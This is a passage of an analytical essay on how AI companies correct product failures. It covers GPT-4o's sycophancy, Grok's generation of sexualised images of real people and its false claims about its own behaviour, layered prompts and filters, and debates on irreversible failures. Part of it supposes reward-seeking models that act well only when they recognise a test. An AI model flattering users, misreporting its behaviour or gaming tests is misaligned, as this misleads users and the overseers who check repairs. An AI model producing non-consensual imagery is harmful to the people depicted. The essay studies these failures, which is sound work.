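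Four days after the pause, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he hoped to have the feature back in the "next couple of weeks, few weeks", according to Reuters' *Google aims to relaunch Gemini AI image tool in a few weeks* (2024). The feature did not return until the end of August. Raghavan had promised extensive testing first, Google changed the image model at the same time, and after the embarrassment, the company also had reason to wait. The six-month delay is therefore an upper limit on how long it took to write a better rule about whom to draw.

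### OpenAI's flattering model

GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025 is the best comparison, because OpenAI traced it mainly to training. The update combined several changes, including some meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they made the model sycophantic.

OpenAI could have noticed the sycophancy before release. Its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test for it. The company released the update anyway, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

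User approval was a poor check on sycophancy. OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, and then judged the result partly by whether people liked it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out to Fortune (2025) that OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, has a section against sycophancy. He found it concerning that OpenAI had released a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it".

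OpenAI moved quickly once it decided the behaviour was unacceptable. The Sunday-night prompt edit reduced much of the harm but left the new weights in use, and restoring the older model took about another day.

The prompt may also have been part of the cause. Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, wrote that the company had launched the update with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects" (quoted in Willison, 2025, *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*). A leaked copy included the instruction to "adapt to the user’s tone and preference". xAI blamed a similar line, about reflecting a post's tone, for Grok's behaviour ten weeks later. In its longer account, OpenAI doesn't mention the launch prompt as a cause, but it does say that users' stored memories, which reach the model as context, made the flattery worse in some cases.

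OpenAI has not published a comparison of the old and new weights under both prompts, which would show how much the prompt mattered. There was a brief natural experiment, because the new weights ran with the revised prompt from Sunday night until the rollback finished. If flattery had fallen to its earlier level by Monday morning, then either the launch prompt had caused most of the increase or the revised prompt was strong enough to cancel the effect of the training. OpenAI said the revised prompt reduced "much of the negative impact", which suggests that neither explanation is quite right.

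OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, so restoring the older version probably reduced the flattery without eliminating it. In its first account, OpenAI still planned to refine both its training and system prompts. It later promised to treat personality problems as a reason to block a release, to test for sycophancy, and in some cases to let volunteers try updates early.

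Checking the repair was harder than making it, because OpenAI had no release test for flattery when the update went out and so had no established measure for deciding when the flattery was gone. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, Adler asks what the tests would have shown if OpenAI had run them.

### Having something to go back to

GPT-4o's new weights were removed sooner than two of Claude Code's three product-layer faults were fixed. Both GPT-4o and Claude Code had an acceptable earlier version to return to, and this seems to matter more for speed than which layer failed. Times in the table run from the decision to act, or from the discovery of the problem where no decision time has been published.

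| | Good earlier version | No good earlier version |
|---|---|---|
| Fault in the product layer | Hours for Grok's July posts; Anthropic reverted the word limit as soon as a test showed harm | About six months for Gemini |
| Fault mainly in the weights | About a day for GPT-4o | More than five months for OpenAI's goblins |

Google had no good earlier version of Gemini's image generation to return to, since it had only just added the feature and the image model had stereotypes of its own. OpenAI's models had all overused goblins to some degree from GPT-5.1 onwards, so rolling back far enough to fix this would have meant giving up several generations of improvement.

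These are a few famous cases, and other differences between them could explain the pattern. Nobody was in a hurry to fix the goblin problem because it was harmless, and Google was replacing its image model anyway. A fair test would need a company's full record of incidents, including those that got little attention, and how long each fault lasted after the decision to fix it.

A fault in the product layer is still more likely than one in the weights to have a good earlier version, and restoring that version takes fewer resources. Anthropic could remove one line from Claude Code's prompt and keep everything else, including the new model it had released that week, whereas OpenAI had to give up every change in its GPT-4o update to get rid of one effect. Old prompts are also easy to keep, while restoring an old model requires its weights and enough computers to serve it to everyone. However,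 a product-layer fault can take longer to correct if nobody knows which change to undo.

### Prompts as patches for trained habits

A company can act while it waits for a better model, as OpenAI's account of the goblins shows. In November 2025, OpenAI's staff first found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175 percent after the launch of GPT-5.1, and "gremlin" by 52 percent. The increase did not seem alarming at the time. After GPT-5.4 made the habit worse, they traced it to the reward for the "Nerdy" personality, which they retired in March 2026.

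By then the habit had had several chances to spread. OpenAI describes a loop in which training rewards playful answers that happen to mention goblins, the model produces more of them, and some become examples in its later training. Staff found many goblins and gremlins in the training examples for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. They removed the reward and filtered the data, but too late for GPT-5.5.

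OpenAI patched the prompt to address GPT-5.5's habit of mentioning goblins. The instruction in Codex forbids the model to mention goblins or any other creature unless it is "absolutely and unambiguously relevant", according to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*. xAI had earlier patched Grok 4's prompt to address its habit of consulting Musk's opinions.

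A patch like this takes little effort and is often good enough. But it only makes the habit less likely, and other text in the input can make it more likely again. Suppose a model mentions goblins in 2 percent of its answers, and a patch subtracts 4 from the log-odds. The rate falls to about 0.04 percent. If a user then asks for a whimsical style, which adds 3, the rate rises to about 0.7 percent. A patch also works only in the products that include it, so a developer who uses the same weights with a different prompt still gets the habit.

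Patches can also hide evidence. OpenAI investigated the goblin references because users and staff kept seeing them. If OpenAI had first responded in November by adding a prompt line to suppress the word, it might have kept using the reward that encouraged it to train more models, and the reward's other effects would have been harder to notice. That risk is tolerable when the habit is mentioning goblins, but if the habit were deceiving users, a company would want to keep testing the model without the patch to find out whether the tendency was getting stronger.

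### Grok's sexualised images

In late December 2025, people on X began asking Grok to undress women and children in real photographs, and the bot posted the results publicly. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. Vergnolle cites a count of at least 23,000 images of children.

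On January 14, 2026, X announced restrictions to stop Grok from undressing real people in images (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*). Independent tests had begun before the announcement and continued after it.

Grok's public account on X did improve. *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026), a study by the European non-profit AI Forensics, found that about half of 20,000 images Grok generated around New Year showed people in minimal clothing, mostly women. By January 13 and 14 the share was below 10 percent, so some safeguard was probably working by the time X made its announcement. But AI Forensics found that Grok's own app and website could still produce far more explicit pictures than the account on X. On January 19 the group was still finding sexual material made with Grok's image tool that appeared to show minors, and it reported this to the French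 authorities.

The same group looked at 2,000 conversations with Grok that day, and an "overwhelming" majority depicted nudity or sexual activity, according to *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (Desmarais, 2026). This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because xAI openly offered a "spicy mode" for adult content, so some of the pictures may have shown invented people, whom the announced restrictions did not cover.

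Reuters ran a more direct test. Nine reporters gave the chatbot clothed photographs of themselves and one another, and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions. They told Grok that the people in the pictures had not consented. Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* gives the results:

| Dates, 2026 | Requests | Sexualised images produced | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 14 to 16 | 55 | 45 | 82% |
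| January 27 to 28 | 43 | 29 | 67% |

The drop between the two batches could easily be due to chance. If every request is treated as independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from a fall of 32 percentage points to a rise of 3. Requests from the same reporter probably aren't independent, so the true interval is probably wider. The second batch is the better measure of how well the restrictions worked, because they may still have been rolling out during the first. Two weeks after the announcement, the private chatbot still complied in about two thirds of cases. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused every identical or near-identical request.

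Grok's description of its own behavior was again unreliable. On January 20, a week before the second batch, it replied to a Euronews journalist that users could not "reliably generate" such pictures.

Outsiders can't tell how much of this failure lay in the weights. An image model can draw undressed people only if it learned to in training, but the differences between Grok's public account and its other services suggest that the restrictions were in the software around particular products. xAI could have switched off the editing of real people's photographs everywhere until it had something better, as Google did with all pictures of people, but it did so only in part.

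Vergnolle argues that xAI chose either to remove Grok's safeguards or not to build them, "in the name of speed, edginess, and market value". Her article is an opinion piece, and xAI's motives are hard to establish from outside. But the rivals' refusals show that current methods could have addressed the problem.

The later stages have been slow. In June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that a WIRED investigation had found explicit pictures of prominent women still on Grok's platform. xAI removed the links WIRED found. Hosting old pictures is a different failure from generating new ones, but both continue the harm to the women pictured.

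Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on January 12. According to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), Ofcom was still gathering evidence on October 14 and had not decided whether X broke the law on illegal content. During the investigation, it found an unrelated gap in X's age checks for pornography. X changed those checks immediately after Ofcom raised the matter, so the company can act quickly when it wants to.

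### Failures that allow no second attempt

In every case so far, the company could try again. In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a cofounder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that the most important AI failure would not allow a second try. Developers can practise on weak systems, where mistakes are survivable. At some point they will run a system capable enough to kill everyone if its goals are wrong, and their methods must work that first time because nobody would be left to correct them. He doesn't consider the problem impossible in principle, and thinks people would probably solve it if they could fail and retry as they do in ordinary science.

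Yudkowsky also expects practice on weaker systems to be a poor guide, because he thinks some problems appear only at dangerous levels of ability. A system that understands its situation well enough might behave as its developers wish until they can no longer stop it, and they would never have seen that problem in a weaker system.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who formerly worked at OpenAI, replied the same month in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He accepts that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try, but expects them to learn a lot beforehand from experiments, failures and ordinary trial and error. He worries more that developers can build a dangerous system before they have solved the problem, because nothing forces them to solve it first. He thinks this makes the problem harder for institutions to handle, but not so much harder for scientists.

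The product failures fit Christiano's reply fairly well. OpenAI learned from the flattery and added tests for it. Grok's images were an institutional failure of the kind he describes, since other companies had already shown how to refuse such requests. These cases can't settle his main disagreement with Yudkowsky, about whether lessons from weak systems apply to much stronger ones. As far as anyone knows, none of the systems here was trying to mislead its makers.

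Speed of correction is the wrong measure for some risks. When a fault does harm at a steady rate, halving the time it stays active halves the total harm, but even a fast rollback can't undo an irreversible event. If each major release carries a 1 percent chance of such an event, the chance of at least one over 50 releases is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 percent, however quickly the company can edit a prompt.

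Correction worked in these cases, where it did, because five conditions held:

- people could see the harm
- the operator was willing to act
- it had a working off switch
- the damage was survivable
- the system did not resist the change

Some of the milder failures were already hard to notice. Grok's praise of Hitler was public, but Anthropic could not at first tell a real decline in quality from ordinary complaints, and flattery can go unreported because many people enjoy it. An agent that inserted subtle security holes into code might do damage for months before anyone connected the holes to a prompt change.

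An operator's willingness to correct a failure depends on what it stands to lose by doing so. Google suffered some embarrassment when it paused the generation of pictures of people. A company whose customers run hospitals or power grids on its model would face a much harder decision, and xAI hesitated when far less was at stake. These companies could switch their products off because they ran them on their own servers, but a developer that has published a model's weights can't recall the copies.

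Damage can be survivable and still be irreversible. The women and children in Grok's pictures can't get every copy deleted. A more serious failure, such as an agent helping someone release a dangerous pathogen, could do most of its harm after the operator switched the agent off.

None of the prompt edits in these cases needed the model's cooperation, and no model tried to prevent one. That could change if models come to care about what their overseers think of them. OpenAI calls a model reward-seeking if it bases its behaviour on what it believes a grader rewards, and the grader can be a monitor on a live product. Such a model might seek approval for its own sake or to avoid modification. OpenAI reports that unfinished versions of several leading models have reasoned explicitly about what their grader wants. This doesn't show that any of them was hiding a fault to protect itself. But a model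 that did so would behave well whenever it recognised a test, so engineers who reran the original prompts to check a repair would see good answers even if the fault remained.

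## Does the safety of AI products depend on parts that break easily?

A company can repair a system prompt in minutes, but someone can ruin it just as quickly. How much this matters depends on where an AI product's safety should come from. Some researchers think it should come from the whole system, including the people and organisations that receive the model's output. The opposing view is that the weights must be safe by themselves, because a protection is weak if one edit can remove it.

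### Harm that the model cannot see

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued for the first view in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). Their main example is a phishing email, which tricks its reader into opening a malicious link or attachment. The text may say only that a project deadline is close and that details are attached. The harmful part is the attachment, which the model never receives, so a model would have to refuse ordinary business emails too in order to avoid writing phishing emails.

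Other kinds of misuse work the same way. A model can't tell whether an essay is somebody's homework. Someone spreading disinformation can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add misleading context afterwards.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor considered giving models more context to help them detect misuse. A model with access to a user's personal information could judge intentions better, but attackers could then try to steal that information through the model. Attackers can also split a job into harmless-looking steps and keep the overall plan in their own software.

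Staff who monitor accounts have an advantage over the model because they can look at hundreds of requests from one account, and sometimes at an attack that has already happened. The model has to answer each request as it arrives.

Narayanan and Kapoor use "system" to mean much more than the product layer. Their preferred defences against phishing are email scanners, browser protections and security training, which mostly belong to organisations other than the AI developer. Editing Grok's prompt at xAI, for example, would not disable a bank's email scanner. Their argument therefore does little to justify relying on a chatbot's own prompt and filters.

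The 2024 essay is also mainly about misuse, and it says the argument applies less strongly to accidents and toxic output. When Grok praised Hitler, the thread alone was enough to show that the reply was hateful. The essay allows some exceptions even within misuse, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used.

Sexual images of adults are harder to classify. Narayanan and Kapoor first listed non-consensual ones as another exception, then corrected themselves after a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether someone consented. They still thought refusing all nudes was a reasonable trade-off. Missing context doesn't explain Grok's failure in January 2026, when it usually produced the images even after Reuters reporters told it that the people in their photographs had not consented.

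A blog post called *AI Safety Is a Category Error* takes the system view further. It describes a hypothetical product whose only possible outputs are "HotDog" and "Not HotDog". However intelligent the model is, the product can only classify food. The argument works for narrow products, but a chatbot limited to two answers would be useless for most purposes. Engineers can apply a weaker version to agents. An agent that can read a folder but not change it can't delete the files, even if it forgets that the folder holds the only copy of someone's data.

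### The case for safe weights

The House members who wrote to Musk in July 2025 came close to the opposing view when they asked why Grok produced Nazi ideology once certain filters were gone. If a chatbot is civil only because of its prompt and filters, those parts have to work in every release and every product that uses the model. Companies edit prompts often, but the weights usually stay the same between model releases, and any protection they provide carries over into other companies' apps.

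Experimental evidence supports this view. Safety prompts may have only a shallow effect inside a model, and a model with latent harmful behaviour can look safe until its prompt changes. An operator who relies on a prompt may be suppressing a dangerous tendency without knowing how strong it is.

Grok's training also seems to have limited the damage from two bad edits in 2025. Neither February's instruction about sources nor May's edit fully controlled Grok's conclusions. In July its training gave no such protection, and the old instructions may even have encouraged something Grok had already learned.

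Every model needs input and serving software, and changing how a model is served can weaken its safeguards even if its weights stay the same. Several mixture-of-experts models, for example, became easier to jailbreak when they ran fewer experts. Narayanan and Kapoor think trained refusals will always be brittle against misuse because the model often lacks the necessary context. They still credit training with reducing harmful and biased output and making misuse harder for casual attackers.

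Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024) that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements for either side don't help. Narayanan and Kapoor had already allowed for exceptions, so the two sides disagree less than their titles suggest.

I think the choice of safeguard should depend mainly on whether the model's input contains enough to recognise the harm. Training can help when it does, as with a hateful thread or a message saying that the person in a photograph hasn't consented. A company that relies only on a filter in those cases is taking an unnecessary risk. A request for a phishing email may contain nothing suspicious, so the protection has to come from something other than training.

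### What two layers can do

Most companies use both trained refusals and filters. Suppose a model produces harmful output in 1 percent of hard cases, such as threads where people try to provoke it, and a filter misses 2 percent of that output. Harmful output then reaches users in 0.02 percent of hard cases (0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002). The table shows what happens if a release switches off the filter, includes a bad prompt edit, or does both.

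| State of the product | Model's harmful output | Share the filter misses | Harmful output that reaches users | Per million hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything works | 1% | 2% | 0.02% | 200 |
| Filter off | 1% | 100% | 1% | 10,000 |
| Bad prompt edit | 20% | 2% | 0.4% | 4,000 |
| Bad prompt edit and filter off | 20% | 100% | 20% | 200,000 |

Switching off the filter makes the product 50 times worse, the bad edit makes it 20 times worse, and the two together make it 1,000 times worse.

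The example also gives a reason to prefer safer weights. If better training cut the model's harmful output to a tenth under both prompts, a tenth as much would reach users in all four situations. A filter that missed a tenth as much would help equally while it was on, but not at all when it was off. But if the bad edit still raised the rate to 20 percent despite the better training, the safer weights would make no difference after that edit.

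The 0.4 percent figure is correct only if the filter still misses 2 percent of harmful replies after the prompt edit. But an edit can change the kind of harmful replies as well as the number. A filter that catches slurs might miss an antisemitic joke about someone's surname. If it missed 10 percent of the new ones, harmful replies would reach users in 2 percent of hard cases, five times the rate in the table.

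### Layers that fail together

How often both layers fail at once depends on whether their failures have a common cause. Suppose 1 percent of releases contain the bad prompt edit and 1 percent switch off the filter. If these faults occur independently, both affect the same release only once in 10,000 releases. Averaged over all releases, the rate of harmful output reaching users in hard cases is

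(0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 20%) × (0.99 × 2% + 0.01 × 100%) ≈ 0.035%.

Now suppose that one mistake always causes both faults. Then 1 release in 100 has both, and the average is

0.99 × 0.02% + 0.01 × 20% ≈ 0.22%.

Each layer still fails in 1 percent of releases, but about six times as much harmful output gets through. A single mistake could break both layers at once, such as a software update that restores an old configuration file containing the bad prompt and a setting that turns the filter off. An employee with permission to change both layers could also break them in a single edit.

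Dung and Mai (2025) give a more extreme example in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. If ten safety techniques each have a 10 percent chance of failing and their failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion. If they all fail under exactly the same conditions, that chance is 10 percent, and nine of the techniques add no protection.

Dung and Mai compared seven ways of making AI systems safe and tentatively concluded that many of them share weaknesses. One shared weakness is a developer's unwillingness to accept the downsides of safety, such as a less capable product. This applies to product layers too, since a company in a hurry may shorten its safety training, leave out a filter and skip the tests that would have shown the filter was missing.

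Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often safety layers fail together in systems that check an agent's proposed actions before it carries them out. Two AI judges each missed 10.5 percent of the actions they should have blocked. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed the same action about 1.1 percent of the time, but this happened 5.2 percent of the time. When an AI judge was combined with a set of fixed rules, the rate at which both missed the same action was close to what independent errors would produce.

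This suggests that two different kinds of checks protect a company better than two similar ones. Yang could not tell whether the judges shared a weakness or some actions were hard for any judge to recognise. The test also did not include attackers who adapted to the checks, and an attacker who learned the rules could write an action that got past them.

A model and its filter can have the same weakness. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) found that filters are more likely to catch a harmful request if the model would have refused it anyway. A filter can therefore do well on a standard test but add little protection against the harmful requests the model would answer.

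A product's overall score can also hide which layer is refusing requests. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) found that a filter was responsible for 0 percent of the refusals credited to it in one setting, 41 to 45 percent in another and 99 percent in a third. In one test, two products used the same model with different filters. One refused all 100 requests, 99 of which its filter had blocked. The other refused 91, though its filter had blocked none.

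In the second product, all the refusals came from the model, so a prompt edit that made the model more compliant could have removed the only protection those tests had shown to work. An operator who looked only at the totals might miss this and think that both products had two working layers.

### Reaching the model without the product

Developers can often use a model without the prompts and filters of its maker's own app, either through an API or by downloading the weights and running it themselves. People argued publicly about the difference between this kind of access and the app in early 2024, when journalists and election officials tested how well AI models answered voters' questions.

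For Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information*, testers sent 26 questions to each of five models through APIs. Of the 130 answers, 51 percent were judged inaccurate by most of the expert raters. Meta's Llama 2, whose weights anyone could download, produced the false claim that Californians can vote by text message.

A Meta spokesman called the test "meaningless" because Llama 2 was for developers, while the public would use the company's Meta AI product. Anthropic said its new pop-up directing voters to a reliable website would not appear through the API.

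The companies' objection was fair, since the test did not measure their own apps. But people also use these models through apps made by others. Proof News noted that the chatbots Perplexity Labs and Poe used Llama 2, and that Meta's developer guide did not mention elections. The guide made developers responsible for assessing the risks of their own applications, so whether voters got a warning depended on which app they used.

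The journalists then asked the companies' consumer chatbots six of the questions, as they reported in Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises*. Meta AI answered every question with a link to a government website, and Gemini suggested a Google search. ChatGPT and Claude answered some questions better than before but never recommended the websites their makers had promised. Anthropic blamed "a couple of bugs" for delaying its election prompt.

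This retest shows that a company can announce a protection that isn't yet working in its own app. It doesn't show how much the product layer helped, because the two tests differed in other ways, including the model weights. The API test used GPT-4, while the retest used the free ChatGPT 3.5.

Two years later, Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) described protections in both the model and the product. Anthropic trains Claude to treat political views evenly, and also tells it to do so in the Claude.ai system prompt. The website also shows a banner directing US voters to TurboVote, a nonpartisan source of voting information. When Anthropic tested its models with questions about the midterm elections, Opus 4.7 searched the web 92 percent of the time and Sonnet 4.6 95 percent.

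Suppose testers asked a model about voting through its API and got many wrong answers, and the model's maker replied that some of its safeguards worked only on its website. The testers could check that explanation by asking the same questions on the website.

If the website made about as many errors as the API, the missing safeguards wouldn't explain most of them. That would mean the safeguards either weren't working on the website or didn't help much with these questions. To compare the two fairly, researchers would send the same questions to the same version of the model on the same day, through both the website and the API, and record whether it searched the web each time.

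States United's *AI and Elections* found that the consumer products ChatGPT and Google's AI did not consistently direct voters to their state's official election website. The additional layers in a maker's own app therefore don't guarantee that it is safe.

Election questions are also a hard case for the view that safe weights are enough. Training can teach a model to admit uncertainty and recommend an official website, but it can't teach the model about a polling place that moves after training ends. The product has to supply that information.

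Downloadable weights raise a more serious problem, because whoever runs the model chooses its prompt and filters. The developer can recommend a filter but can't make anyone use it. In the invented example, someone who runs the model without a filter gets harmful output in 1 percent of hard cases, and someone who also writes a bad prompt gets it in 20 percent. The downloader can also train the model further to weaken its refusals.

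Anthropic's election tests suggest what a model might do without such protection. The company tested whether its models could plan and run a political manipulation campaign without human help. Its latest models refused nearly every task with training and safeguards in place, but Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half without the safeguards, though Anthropic said the models would still need substantial human direction in practice. It did not report separate results for the training and the other safeguards, so the results don't show how much protection would remain if someone had only the weights.

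Narayanan and Kapoor point out that one clear advantage of closed models is that their operators can monitor requests and look for misuse later. They propose requiring anyone who hosts a model for others, whether its weights are open or closed, to monitor and report misuse. This would cover many people who use open models through a website, but not someone who runs a model on a private computer.

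### Who may edit the instructions?

Other protections can limit the harm from a bad edit, but somebody still has to decide who may make edits. At xAI, an unauthorised change by an employee or a deliberate one by the owner, Elon Musk, could reach millions of people within hours. Access controls and a second reviewer help prevent unauthorised changes, but they do much less to restrain Musk, because the reviewers work for him.

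In July 2025, days after Grok's antisemitic posts, the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI. That month, ten Jewish House Democrats asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth whether Musk could "unilaterally access, modify, or influence" the version of Grok that the Pentagon would use, according to Jewish Insider's *Jewish Democrats press Pentagon about Grok contract after antisemitic meltdown*. They also asked what would prevent unauthorised changes and whether the department had audited the program.

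The House members' question about Musk's access was reasonable whatever had caused the antisemitic posts, because Musk wrote that July that he had spent hours trying to correct Grok's politics through its system prompt. They suspected his direct influence partly because he had announced that Grok was "significantly improved" four days before the posts. That timing is weak evidence, since xAI later traced the posts to an accidental code update.

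Jewish Insider reported that senators led by Jon Ossoff, in a later letter, asked Hegseth about the use of Grok in Defense Department networks, including what safeguards would keep it from promoting antisemitism and conspiracy theories. Safeguards against bad output only partly resolve the question of who has authority over Grok. If Musk or an xAI employee could change them without the Pentagon's approval, a successful audit would apply only to the version tested.

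Putting more of the protection in the weights would slow down such changes, but the company that owns a model also controls its retraining. If Musk wanted a model with different politics, xAI could train one, though that would take longer than editing a sentence in the system prompt.

The delay is still useful. Retraining usually involves more people, and any of them might notice a problem, object or tell a journalist. It also makes some accidents much less likely, such as changing a model's behavior by mistakenly restoring a few lines of old code. But training can cause accidents too, as OpenAI found when GPT-4o flattered users and later models kept mentioning goblins.

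A deliberate change to the weights can also be harder to detect and undo than a change to the prompt. Users found the February instruction about Musk because they could read it. When Grok's answers about him softened again that spring, nobody outside xAI could tell why. A change in the weights would affect even developers who use the model with their own prompts, and they couldn't undo it by deleting an instruction.

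So safe weights protect users better against mistakes than against a determined owner. A customer such as the Pentagon could protect itself from sudden changes by running its own copy of the weights, prompt and filters, and approving each update before using it. It would have to test those updates itself, including urgent fixes, and would still depend on xAI's training decisions for any newer model.
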